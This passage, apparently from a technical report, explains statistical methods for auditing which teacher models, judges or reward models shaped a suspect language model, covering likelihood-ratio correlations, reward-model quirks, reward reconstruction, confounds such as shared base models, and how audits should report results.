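Taking answers from both models avoids a problem with very improbable text. Suppose a strange word has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model and one in a million under the suspect. Its log-ratio is 6.9, far more than the 0.9 for a word that rises from 20% to 50%, even though the strange word will almost never appear. Christian and colleagues solved this for single words by multiplying the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the strange word's value to almost zero and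 the common word's to 0.32. Sampling whole answers equally from the two models has much the same effect.

The auditor then subtracts each prompt's average from its log-ratios and from its scores, and correlates what remains. Without this step, the scores of a reward model that rates every answer to an easy question highly could correlate with the suspect's log-ratios, positively or negatively, merely because Z(x) also varies from prompt to prompt. The log-ratio should be the total for the whole answer, because the derivation doesn't hold for a per-token average. But totals vary more for long answers, so the auditor should also check that the correlation holds after controlling for length.

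Say the log-ratio has a correlation of 0.42 with C and 0.38 with another public reward model, E, and that C's and E's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with each other. The partial correlation measures how closely the log-ratio follows C after removing what E can predict:

(0.42 − 0.38 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.38²)(1 − 0.80²)) ≈ 0.21.

Swapping C and E gives about 0.08. C therefore explains something in the suspect's training that E doesn't, and E adds much less to what C explains.

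If E matched the suspect only because it resembles C, its correlation with the suspect would be about 0.42 × 0.80, or 0.34, and its partial correlation would be zero. The actual values are 0.38 and 0.08, which suggests that E's resemblance to C doesn't fully explain the match. The developer may have used both reward models, or a third one that resembles C more than it resembles E. The test is closed-set, meaning it always picks one of the candidates, unless the auditor also requires C's lead to be larger than is usual for models trained without C.

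The difference between 0.42 and 0.38 is small, and whether it is significant depends on how many of the answers the auditor treats as independent. There are 4,000 answers, eight to each of 500 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a lot in common. Treating all 4,000 as independent would put the difference at more than four standard errors. If each prompt were worth only one independent answer, the difference would be about 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant.

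The auditor can find where the result falls between these extremes by resampling prompts. The auditor draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps all eight answers to each drawn prompt together. The auditor then recalculates both correlations and their difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. If C has the higher correlation in at least 97.5% of the repetitions, its lead is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts. If there are several controls, C should beat each of them.

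The choice of controls matters most, because reward models resemble others built on the same language model. Christian and colleagues report that, across ten leading reward models, the choice between Gemma and Llama as the base explained over a quarter of the variation in how differently the models ranked single words. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, and the highest-scoring word was "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version. When Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models identically, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference comparisons, which still didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen.

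If C is a Llama reward model and all the controls are built on Gemma models, the auditor may have found only that the suspect's reward model came from the Llama family. The controls should include at least one reward model with C's base model and different preference data, and another with C's preference data and a different base model.

Developers also have a practical reason to choose a reward model from the student's own family. *RewardBench 2*, a 2025 study that introduced a benchmark of the same name, used several reward models to train an early version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model based on Llama. Reward models that scored well on the benchmark often failed to improve the student if they had been built from a different starting model. Reward models from the student's family are therefore more plausible candidates before any testing, but they are also the hardest to tell apart.

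The same comparison could work for a judge like B, which gives verdicts instead of scores, because DPO directly widens the gap between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's. The auditor would show B pairs of answers and count how often it picks the one with the higher log-ratio, then do the same with other judges. If B picks that answer in 64% of pairs and the other judges do so in 57% to 59%, B is the best match. Unlike the test for favouritism, this one measures what changed during training, so any of B's preferences that the reference model already satisfied don't raise its agreement rate.

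### A version that needs only text

An auditor without log-likelihoods can compare how much the suspect's scores improve on the reference model's under each reward model. Both models answer the same prompts, each reward model scores all the answers, and the gain is the suspect's average score minus the reference model's. Reward models use different scales, so the auditor divides each gain by the typical spread of that reward model's scores among the reference model's answers to a single prompt.

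| | Reward model C | Reward model E |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, reference model | 2.0 | 0.100 |
| Average score, suspect | 3.5 | 0.164 |
| Standard deviation within a prompt | 1.5 | 0.080 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The optimum formula predicts this pattern if C trained the suspect. For small changes, the gain under any other reward model, in standard deviations, should equal the gain under the true reward model multiplied by the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.80, a gain of 1.0 under C implies a gain of 0.8 under E. If E had been the true reward model, the gain would be larger under E than under C. The expected difference is only a fifth of the larger gain, and it shrinks to a twentieth if the correlation is 0.95.

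A small gain in a reward model's score doesn't rule out that the student was trained against it, because some reward models change their students slowly. Razin and colleagues, studying what makes a reward model a good teacher, trained copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model against reward models whose scores they had put on the same scale. After one pass through the prompts, the students' gains in training reward had a correlation of 0.98 with how much their reward models' scores had varied across the starting model's answers. They then trained several other models against four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on a standard benchmark, produced the largest gains in its own score every time, because its scores varied most. The gains differed greatly between students, even though each student was scored by the reward model it had trained against.

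The auditor should therefore compare C's lead over E for the suspect with its lead for control models. Suppose C leads E by 0.2 standard deviations for the suspect, and by −0.1, 0.0, 0.1 and 0.25 for four controls that had no connection to C. The suspect's lead is then within the range seen in the controls.

The controls should include students of the suspect's likely teachers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that reward models systematically favour or penalise answers that resemble a particular language model's writing. If assistant A taught the suspect and reward model C favours A's style, the suspect's answers will score higher under C even if the developer never used C. Other students of A should show the same gain. The log-likelihood version has this problem too if the reference model predates the suspect's learning from A.

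### Probing for a reward model's quirks

A reward model's mistakes should be better evidence than its sensible preferences, for the same reason that shared wrong answers are better evidence of descent than shared correct ones. If C rewards a feature that people don't value, a student may have learned to produce it. The auditor looks up or measures each candidate's mistakes, writes probes that could elicit them from the suspect, and compares the suspect's answers with the reference model's.

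Fein and colleagues documented several such quirks in five public reward models, three from the Skywork series, one from the research institute Ai2, and an older one based on a network called DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, a correct answer padded to about 480 words, and an incorrect answer of about 180 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often at either length. The DeBERTa model preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one, probably because their developers had tried to remove the usual preference for length.

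They also added "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without this hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

A quirk can help identify a reward model only if it differs between reward models. A suspect that hedges less than its reference model could have trained against any of the five. If its answers also became much longer, the DeBERTa model is a more likely source than the newer ones, though a wordy teacher would also lengthen answers. The auditor could also use the question about the greatest thing ever. A shift towards "Freedom" would point to a Llama reward model, and a shift towards "Love" to a Gemma one. The auditor would need to measure the shift from the reference model, since a suspect built on Llama may favour "Freedom" from the start.

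With enough quirks, the auditor can count how often the suspect moved in each candidate's direction. Suppose C and E have opposite preferences on ten features, and the suspect moved in C's direction on nine of them. If each direction were equally likely, the chance of nine or more would be about 0.011. This calculation assumes the features are independent, but a longer answer has more room for hedges, headings and examples, so several apparent quirks may reflect a single preference for length.

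A student model doesn't always pick up its reward model's quirks. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against one of the Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. That reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, which would lead an auditor to expect an unusually confident student, but the student's expressed confidence stayed at its starting level. Confidence and hedging are not quite the same measurement, but the result suggests that auditors should be careful about predicting a student's behaviour from a reward model's scores on artificial pairs of answers.

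When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward, the student's answers became shorter, as intended, but the student also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Developers often add such corrections, and an outsider may not know about them. An auditor looking for the effects of the original reward model would have found no unusual confidence in the student trained without the penalty, and could have attributed the other student's confidence to a different reward model.

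The best quirk probes would therefore come from students whose reward model is known. The auditor could train a small model against each candidate reward model, with and without a length penalty, and keep the probes on which the students differ reliably. This takes much more compute than measuring the reward models directly, but it tests whether differences in their scores carry over to the students' behaviour, which the auditor would otherwise have to assume.

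### Reconstructing the reward from answers

An auditor can try to reconstruct the reward from the suspect model's behaviour and then compare it with real reward models, rather than starting from a list of candidates. Inferring a reward that would explain observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Robotics researchers used it long before anyone applied it to language models.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt on language models in *Insights from the Inverse*. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then fitted a new reward function that scored non-toxic sentences higher than toxic ones by a clear margin. It classified held-out sentences as toxic or not with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

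These figures are weak evidence about whether an auditor could identify the original reward model, because they measure agreement with human labels. The reconstructed rewards were slightly more accurate than the original, and a reconstruction that corrects the original's mistakes loses the features that would distinguish the original from other toxicity detectors. The fitting also used labelled sentences from a public dataset, so some of the accuracy may come from those labels instead of the trained model's behaviour.

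Joselowitz and colleagues also found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem known as non-identifiability. They saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting on the smaller model. Eight of these functions classified toxic text about equally well, but some strongly penalised toxic sentences while others gave large rewards to harmless ones. They consider this variety useful for exploring what a model might have learned, but it is a serious weakness for an auditor trying to identify one reward model.

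A more recent method gets much closer to the original reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, train a network to recognise the aligned model's answers. For each prompt, the network receives five answers in random order, one from the aligned model and four from the same model before reinforcement learning. It scores each answer, and the probability it assigns to an answer being the aligned model's is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all five. If it scores the aligned model's answer 2 and the other four 0, it assigns the aligned model's answer a probability of 65%.

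Training the network to make the right answer more probable turns its scores into an estimate of the log-ratio, because an answer is a good guess to the extent that the trained model is more likely than the earlier model to write it. The method therefore needs only generated text, but a lot of it. The main experiments used comparisons from 50,000 prompts.

Beigi and colleagues tested this reward reconstruction method on Llama 2 7B models they had trained against five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. When two answers were compared, the same one scored higher under both rewards in 83.8% to 87.8% of cases. With 5,000 comparisons instead of 50,000, the best correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

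They also proved that, under the optimum formula, behaviour determines the reward except for a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't matter, because an auditor compares answers to the same prompt. But the proof assumes unlimited data and a student at the optimum. In practice, an auditor also can't check the scores of answers that neither model ever writes, so reward models that differ only on those answers will look the same.

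Beigi and colleagues compared each reconstruction only with the reward model that had produced it, so a correlation of 0.87 is not enough to identify the true reward model. If another reward model has a correlation of 0.80 with the true one, its correlation with the reconstruction could be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.99, which means the reconstruction could match the wrong reward model better than the right one.

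In one check, they trained new students against the reconstructed rewards, with the same settings as the original training, and had GPT-4 compare the new students' answers with those of the original students. The new students won between 45.8% and 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. Rewards that agree only moderately well can therefore produce students that a judge rates almost equally, which is discouraging for any test that uses only answer quality.

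The students' probabilities still differed noticeably. In one comparison, the KL divergence from the original student was 0.0458 for the model before reinforcement learning and 0.024 for the new student. By this measure, training on the reconstructed reward removed only about half the difference, even though it raised the win rate from 18.2% to 48.1%. An auditor with log-likelihoods may be able to distinguish students whose text looks the same. However, part of the remaining difference could come from chance in training, and the comparison didn't include a second student trained on the true reward, which would have helped show how much.

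Researchers could answer the main question with the existing models and fairly little extra work. They could compare each of the five reconstructions with all five reward models and count how often the right one ranks first. They could then remove the right one and count how often a wrong one still appears to match. To make the test realistic, they would need to add reward models that share a base model or preference data with the true one, and repeat the training with several random seeds.

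## Missed traces and false matches

Developers usually mix text from several models, rewrite and filter it, train a student model on it, and then train the student further. Any of these steps can weaken a teacher's trace until a test misses it. These steps also create links between many developers' models, so a test can find a real resemblance and still name the wrong upstream model.

### Several teachers at once

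Many of the tests depend on one candidate standing out, so a second real teacher can hide the first. The likelihood procedure, for example, accepts the best candidate only if its drop in loss exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin. Suppose the suspect learned from both A and B, and its loss fell by 0.14 on A's text, 0.12 on B's and 0.03 on D's. A leads B by only 0.02, below the 0.067 threshold from the controlled experiments. The procedure would report no teacher, although A and B are both far ahead of D.

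An auditor can avoid this by comparing each candidate with models that can't have taught the suspect. If the loss fell by between 0.01 and 0.05 on the text of a dozen such models, both A and B would stand out.

Rawat and colleagues validated their test only on students with a single teacher, whose text came in the last stage of training. There is some evidence that two teachers can both leave a visible trace. Jang and colleagues studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right. Its instruction data included answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After this training, the model's sentence patterns had moved towards both teachers, and they stayed closer to both in four later versions. The study measured each teacher's lead against the average of all the other candidates, so one candidate with a similar score couldn't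 cancel it. But Jang and colleagues knew who the teachers were, and they didn't test whether an auditor would have picked both from the list of candidates.

### The cost of dilution

Mixing in other text also shrinks each teacher's trace. The standardised effect measures the size of a trace relative to noise. It is the average difference a test looks for, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across probes.

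With n probes, the average has a standard error of 1/√n in these units, so an effect of d should lie about d√n standard errors above zero. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a result of at least 1.645 standard errors. Power is the probability that the test detects a real effect, and 80% power requires the expected result to be another 0.842 standard errors higher. The auditor therefore needs

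n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)².

Detecting an effect of 0.5 takes about 25 probes. If A wrote only a tenth of the training text and the effect shrank in proportion, to 0.05, the auditor would need about 2,500 probes. If A wrote only a hundredth, the auditor would need about 250,000.

As in a style test, extra probes can't remove the differences between models with no link to A. If those models' true averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.04, a suspect with an effect of 0.05 would be only 1.25 standard deviations above the typical unlinked model, even with unlimited probes. About one unlinked model in ten would score at least as high. A suspect with the undiluted effect of 0.5 would be 12.5 standard deviations above the typical unlinked model.

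Kuditipudi and colleagues' descent test, which uses training order, avoids this limit because random shuffling gives it an exact null hypothesis. The correlations it detects are usually between 0.001 and 0.1. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 with 80% power would take about 62,000 training examples, but the auditor can keep adding examples until the result is clear, which isn't guaranteed to work in tests for a teacher.

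A trace doesn't always shrink in proportion to the teacher's share. *Asking Back* (2026) studied a mark planted in the way a teacher interacts with users. In every model family tested, detection in students rose steadily with the share of the teacher's answers that carried the mark. When a fifth of those answers carried it, the OLMo student showed the mark more often than its teacher.

### Training data on one subject

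Developers often want only one skill from a teacher, such as mathematics or programming. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how the subject of the training data affects a planted mark in *The Shape of Ownership*. Their method, PROSE, marks a model's answers on one subject through the logical structure of the closing sentence. For mathematics, the owner writes private templates that fix how the sentence relates a calculation to its result, but not its words or numbers. The owner then fine-tunes the model on answers that fit the templates, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text.

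The owner checks a suspect model by asking it 100 new questions on the subject and counting the closing sentences that fit a template. Unmarked models produce up to about three accidental matches per 100 answers. A threshold of 22 keeps the chance of a false match below one in a thousand.

Sun, Chen and colleagues marked a copy of Qwen2.5-3B and trained students on 1,000 examples each, varying the share that came from school mathematics questions. The student with no mathematics examples showed no detectable mark. The student with 50 mathematics examples (5%) produced 57 marked answers out of 100, and students with larger shares produced about 90. Five other planted fingerprints did not carry over to the students at any share.

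The auditor's choice of questions matters just as much. The marked model used the templates in 98 of 100 mathematics answers and in none of 500 answers to questions from five other benchmarks. If an auditor gave the 5% student 100 mixed questions, five of them mathematics, the student would produce about three marked answers, no more than an unmarked model might.

PROSE is a favourable case because the owner planted the mark and knows where to look. An auditor searching for a natural trace has to guess which subject to test. If A leaves no trace in a suspect's everyday conversation, that is only weak evidence that the developer didn't buy A's mathematics answers or code.

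### When a student falls back on its old habits

A student doesn't follow its teacher in every sentence. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied how often students follow the teacher's behaviour on new questions and how often they return to their original patterns. The students were two small models that DeepSeek had trained on text from its R1 models, and LIMO-v2, which had several teachers. The questions came from a mathematics competition and a graduate-level science test.

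They calculated the probability of each sentence in a student's answer under three models: the teacher, the student before distillation and the finished student. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that sentences of different lengths could be compared. These invented numbers illustrate the four types of sentence.

| Type of sentence | Teacher | Original student | Finished student |
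|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Student's own | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Boosted | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Shared | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

A boosted sentence is one that the teacher and the original student were about equally likely to write, but that training made more probable. The teacher's sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the total on average, so the students had mostly not reverted to their original behaviour.

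The teacher's sentences were most common near the start of an answer. One reason is that the original student couldn't produce the special marker that opens a reasoning passage. Many early sentences also analyse the question and plan the solution, which Liu and colleagues think may be a habit of the teacher. Boosted sentences became more common within a few steps.

An auditor should therefore pay particular attention to the openings of answers. Boosted sentences are less useful for telling candidates apart, because any teacher with the same habit could have strengthened it in the student. Even a "teacher's" sentence might have been just as likely to come from another candidate, because the label means only that the teacher was likelier than the original student to write it. Repeating the analysis for every candidate would solve this, but it requires token probabilities for text the auditor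 chooses, which commercial services rarely provide.

### Rewriting by another model

A developer may have B rewrite A's answers before training on them, for example to correct mistakes or give them all the same layout. Rawat and colleagues didn't determine whether their test would then identify A, B, both or neither. Other tests suggest that this depends on which features of A's answers remain after rewriting. Classifiers could still identify the original author of paraphrased answers if they had trained on similar paraphrases. However, removing a student's style or formatting nearly halved the favouritism shown by one pair of judges. Paraphrasing can also weaken or remove a watermark, a hidden pattern that an owner plants in a model's text, although *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a detector that mild rewriting didn't affect.

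An auditor who suspects rewriting can test "A's answers rewritten by B" as an extra candidate alongside A and B, although the auditor has to guess what instructions B was given. If the trained model matches this combination better than it matches either model alone, both probably had a role. If it matches only B, B may have written or edited the training text, but the source of the content remains uncertain.

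### Later training

Developers usually continue training a student after it has learned from a teacher's text, often with reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues designed their text-only test, SCOUT, for this situation. It counts sequences of three to five part-of-speech labels in each candidate's answers and discards the 15% of sequences that vary least between candidates. It then measures the distance between the suspect's answers and each candidate's average profile, and calculates

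score = (suspect's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances.

Suppose the suspect is 0.50 from A's profile, while the other candidates are 0.62 from it on average, with a spread of 0.08. A's score is −1.5. The suspect is 0.45 from B's profile, and the other candidates average 0.47 with a spread of 0.05, so B's score is −0.4. SCOUT picks A, which has the lower score. The suspect is closer to B's profile than to A's, but the other candidates are, on average, almost as close to B's profile as the suspect is.

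The trace of a teacher often survived later training. SCOUT, the text-only test, picked R1 for all twelve further-trained versions of R1's students. With only five mathematics questions, it was still right for an average of 10.7 of the twelve. R1's lead had grown since the original distillation in seven of the twelve models on one collection of mathematics questions, but in only three on the other. Jang and colleagues also followed 13 published training sequences with five teachers. In every sequence, the model's writing moved towards the teacher's during distillation, and at every later checkpoint it was still closer to the teacher's than at the start.

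Supervised fine-tuning on new text is more likely to hide an earlier teacher. Jang and colleagues found that it could make the earlier teacher unidentifiable by every method they tested, and they warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that the developer never used it. If the developer has released several checkpoints, the auditor should test the earlier ones as well as the latest. An auditor who has only the final model can report at most that the behaviour tested shows no trace of the suspected teacher.

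Signs of shared weights seem more durable. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a Pythia model after 140,000 training steps on examples from its first 70,000 steps. Its likelihoods still followed the order in which it had seen them, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. PROSE's planted mark also survived fine-tuning on each of four other datasets, one of them in mathematics.

### How entangled models are

Many false matches arise because developers build their models from the same parts. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, traced these parts through public documents. In their system, ModSleuth, an AI agent reads a release's papers, web pages and code, then lists every model and dataset used to develop it. The agent repeats this for each item on the list, and so on upstream. They applied it to four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the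 research institute Ai2, Nemotron 3 Super from NVIDIA and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face.

The agent found 1,060 dependencies that another AI model could verify, in chains of up to eight steps. In a broader count of 1,654, between 75% and 82% of each release's dependencies came from outside the developer's organisation. Only 28 involved building a model from another model's weights, whereas 350 involved operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it. The same few models were used repeatedly for these operations and as judges. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was used 70 times, DeepSeek-R1 43 times and Llama 3.3 70B 36 times.

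The main text of the DR Tulu paper says that OpenAI models generated its training data. But its appendix mentions data from a research tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. An auditor who had read only the main text might have dismissed a correct detection of Claude as a false match.

SmolLM3's training data includes web pages about mathematics that a small classifier selected. The classifier learned from ratings by Llama 3 70B, so Llama influenced SmolLM3 without writing any of these pages. For Olmo 3, Qwen3-32B both wrote answers for preference training and judged answers during reinforcement learning, so a match between the two models wouldn't show which role caused it.

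These counts are a lower bound because they include only what developers have disclosed. A model with few recorded dependencies may just have a more secretive developer, which makes it harder to choose controls. Documentation can also be wrong. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a Pythia model labelled as trained on text without duplicates, but its likelihoods correlated with the order of the training data that included duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. An auditor should therefore run the test on the controls too and investigate any that look linked to a candidate.

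### Other explanations for a match

If the suspect and A come from the same base model, they may share habits that neither learned from the other. The right controls are models that other developers built on that base without A's text. If these controls resemble A as much as the suspect does, the shared base explains the match.

Similar pretraining data can make separately trained models look related. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed this with the next-token descent test of Nikolić and colleagues. They compared two 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models trained independently, one on a large text collection and the other on the same collection without duplicates. The models' similarity was 79.8%, higher than the 77.1% between the first model and one of its fine-tuned descendants. Ten unrelated controls scored between 49% and 65%, so the test would have classified the two Pythia models as related,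 with a p-value of about 0.00001. Using the second model as a control would expose such false matches, but the test would then also miss the real descendant.

The suspect may also write like A without having seen any of A's text, because another model, D, taught them both. To check for this, the auditor should add D to the candidate set and use other students of D as controls. If the style classifier assigns 40% of the suspect's answers to A, and between 37% and 42% of the answers of four other models that D taught, the suspect's 40% is no evidence of a separate link with A. DeepSeek-R1 is an obvious candidate for D whenever two recent reasoning models look alike, because it has many recorded uses as a teacher.

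Influence may also have gone in the opposite direction. If A learned from the suspect, their writing will match, and the likelihood test can also wrongly identify A as the teacher. A's text will resemble the suspect's own, so the suspect will probably assign it a higher likelihood than the reference model does. To check, the auditor can repeat the test with answers from a version of A released before the suspect. If the match disappears, A may have been the student.

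Release dates alone may not show which model influenced the other when both developers release successive versions. DeepSeek-R1 came out between QwQ-32B-Preview and QwQ-32B, so the likelihood matches between these models are compatible with influence in both directions. The auditor therefore has to name exact versions, not just model families.

A model can pick up some of A's habits from chatbot text on the web, even if its developer never deliberately collected A's text. To check for this, the auditor can compare the suspect with control models pretrained on web pages from the same months, preferably by developers who have documented their other data. It also helps to test the suspect's base model. If both the base model and the controls resemble A, the web is a likely source. If the resemblance appears only after instruction training, direct use of A's text becomes more plausible. A match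 in the base model doesn't rule out deliberate use, because developers sometimes add synthetic text before instruction training.

For reward models, shared preference data can have the same effect as a common teacher. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super with a reward model built on a Qwen3 model, using preference data that included HelpSteer3 and part of a public collection from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena. Suppose candidate C is a different reward model also trained on HelpSteer3. An auditor might find that Nemotron's preferences follow C's scores, even though NVIDIA never used C. The auditor could check for this with a control reward model trained on HelpSteer3 but built on a different base. If Nemotron's preferences followed the control's scores just as closely, that would point to the shared data rather than to C.

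### How often a positive result is right

The probability that a positive result is correct also depends on how common real links are among the models tested. For teachers new to the likelihood procedure, Rawat and colleagues had 13 correct detections out of 19 and 5 false ones out of 19. Suppose an auditor applies the procedure to 100 suspects with the same error rates.

| Suspects with a real link | Correct positives | False positives | Positives that are correct | Negatives that hide a real link |
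|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 39% | 10% |
| 50 of 100 | 34.2 | 13.2 | 72% | 30% |

If one in five suspected models has a real link, most positive results are wrong, because unlinked models outnumber linked ones four to one. If half have a link, a positive result is right about 72% of the time, but nearly a third of negative results are wrong. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a strongly suspected model has no link.

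The error rates are uncertain because they come from only 19 students. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 51% for the false-positive rate and about 43% to 87% for the detection rate. If one suspect in five has a link, the 39% chance that a match is real could be as low as 17% or as high as 70% at the extremes of both intervals.

SCOUT did better in similar experiments on mathematics, detecting 18 of 19 students and making no false detections. But no false detections in 19 trials is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 15%. At that rate, if one in five suspects had a link, about 62% of SCOUT's positive results would be correct.

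A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Positive results from two independent tests, each as strong as the likelihood procedure, would raise the probability of a link from 20% to about 63%. If a common teacher would mislead both tests in the same way, the probability stays near the 39% reached after the first positive.

The auditor should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the investigation began because users thought the new release sounded like A, that resemblance may already account for the auditor's initial 50% estimate. A style test would partly confirm what the users had noticed, so it should raise the estimate less than independent evidence would, such as account records or a test of a different kind of behaviour.

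### What an audit should report

| Test | Access to the suspect | What can hide the trace | What can mimic it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Generated text | Other teachers' text, rewriting, later fine-tuning | Chatbot text on the web, a common teacher |
| Refusals and chosen probes | Generated text, or next tokens for some descent tests | Training data without refusals, later safety training | A shared base model, habits common at the time |
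| Change in likelihood | Log-likelihoods, also from a reference model | Hidden reasoning, special prompts, an unsuitable reference model | A common teacher, influence in the opposite direction |
| A judge's favouritism | Generated text | Mixed training data, removal of style or formatting | High-quality answers, a related judge |
| Hidden preferences | Log-likelihoods in most cases | A judge and student with different base models | Shifts that any judge would cause |
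| Agreement with a reward model | Generated text or log-likelihoods | Short training, added penalties | Shared preference data, related reward models |

An audit report should identify the exact version of the suspect model, the dates of the tests, and whether the auditor ran the model's weights or used a web service. It should list the candidates, controls and reference model, with the reason for choosing each. Readers also need to know whether the auditor fixed the probes and the threshold before seeing the suspect model's answers.

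The auditor should report results for every candidate, including the size, uncertainty and p-value of each effect. The report should also state how often the same procedure gives a positive result for models without the link, and what share of positives would be correct under a few stated assumptions about how common such links are. The conclusion should name the role that the test can detect, since evidence that a candidate supplied training text isn't evidence that it judged answers. It should also list which alternative explanations the controls ruled out and which remain.

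An auditor who reports a negative result should also state the smallest effect that the test could reliably have found. With 400 independent probes, a one-sided 5% test has 80% power to detect a standardised effect of about 0.12. The auditor could then write that 400 mathematics probes revealed no trace of A, and that the test would have detected an effect of that size four times out of five. The test does not support the much stronger claim that the developer did not use A.
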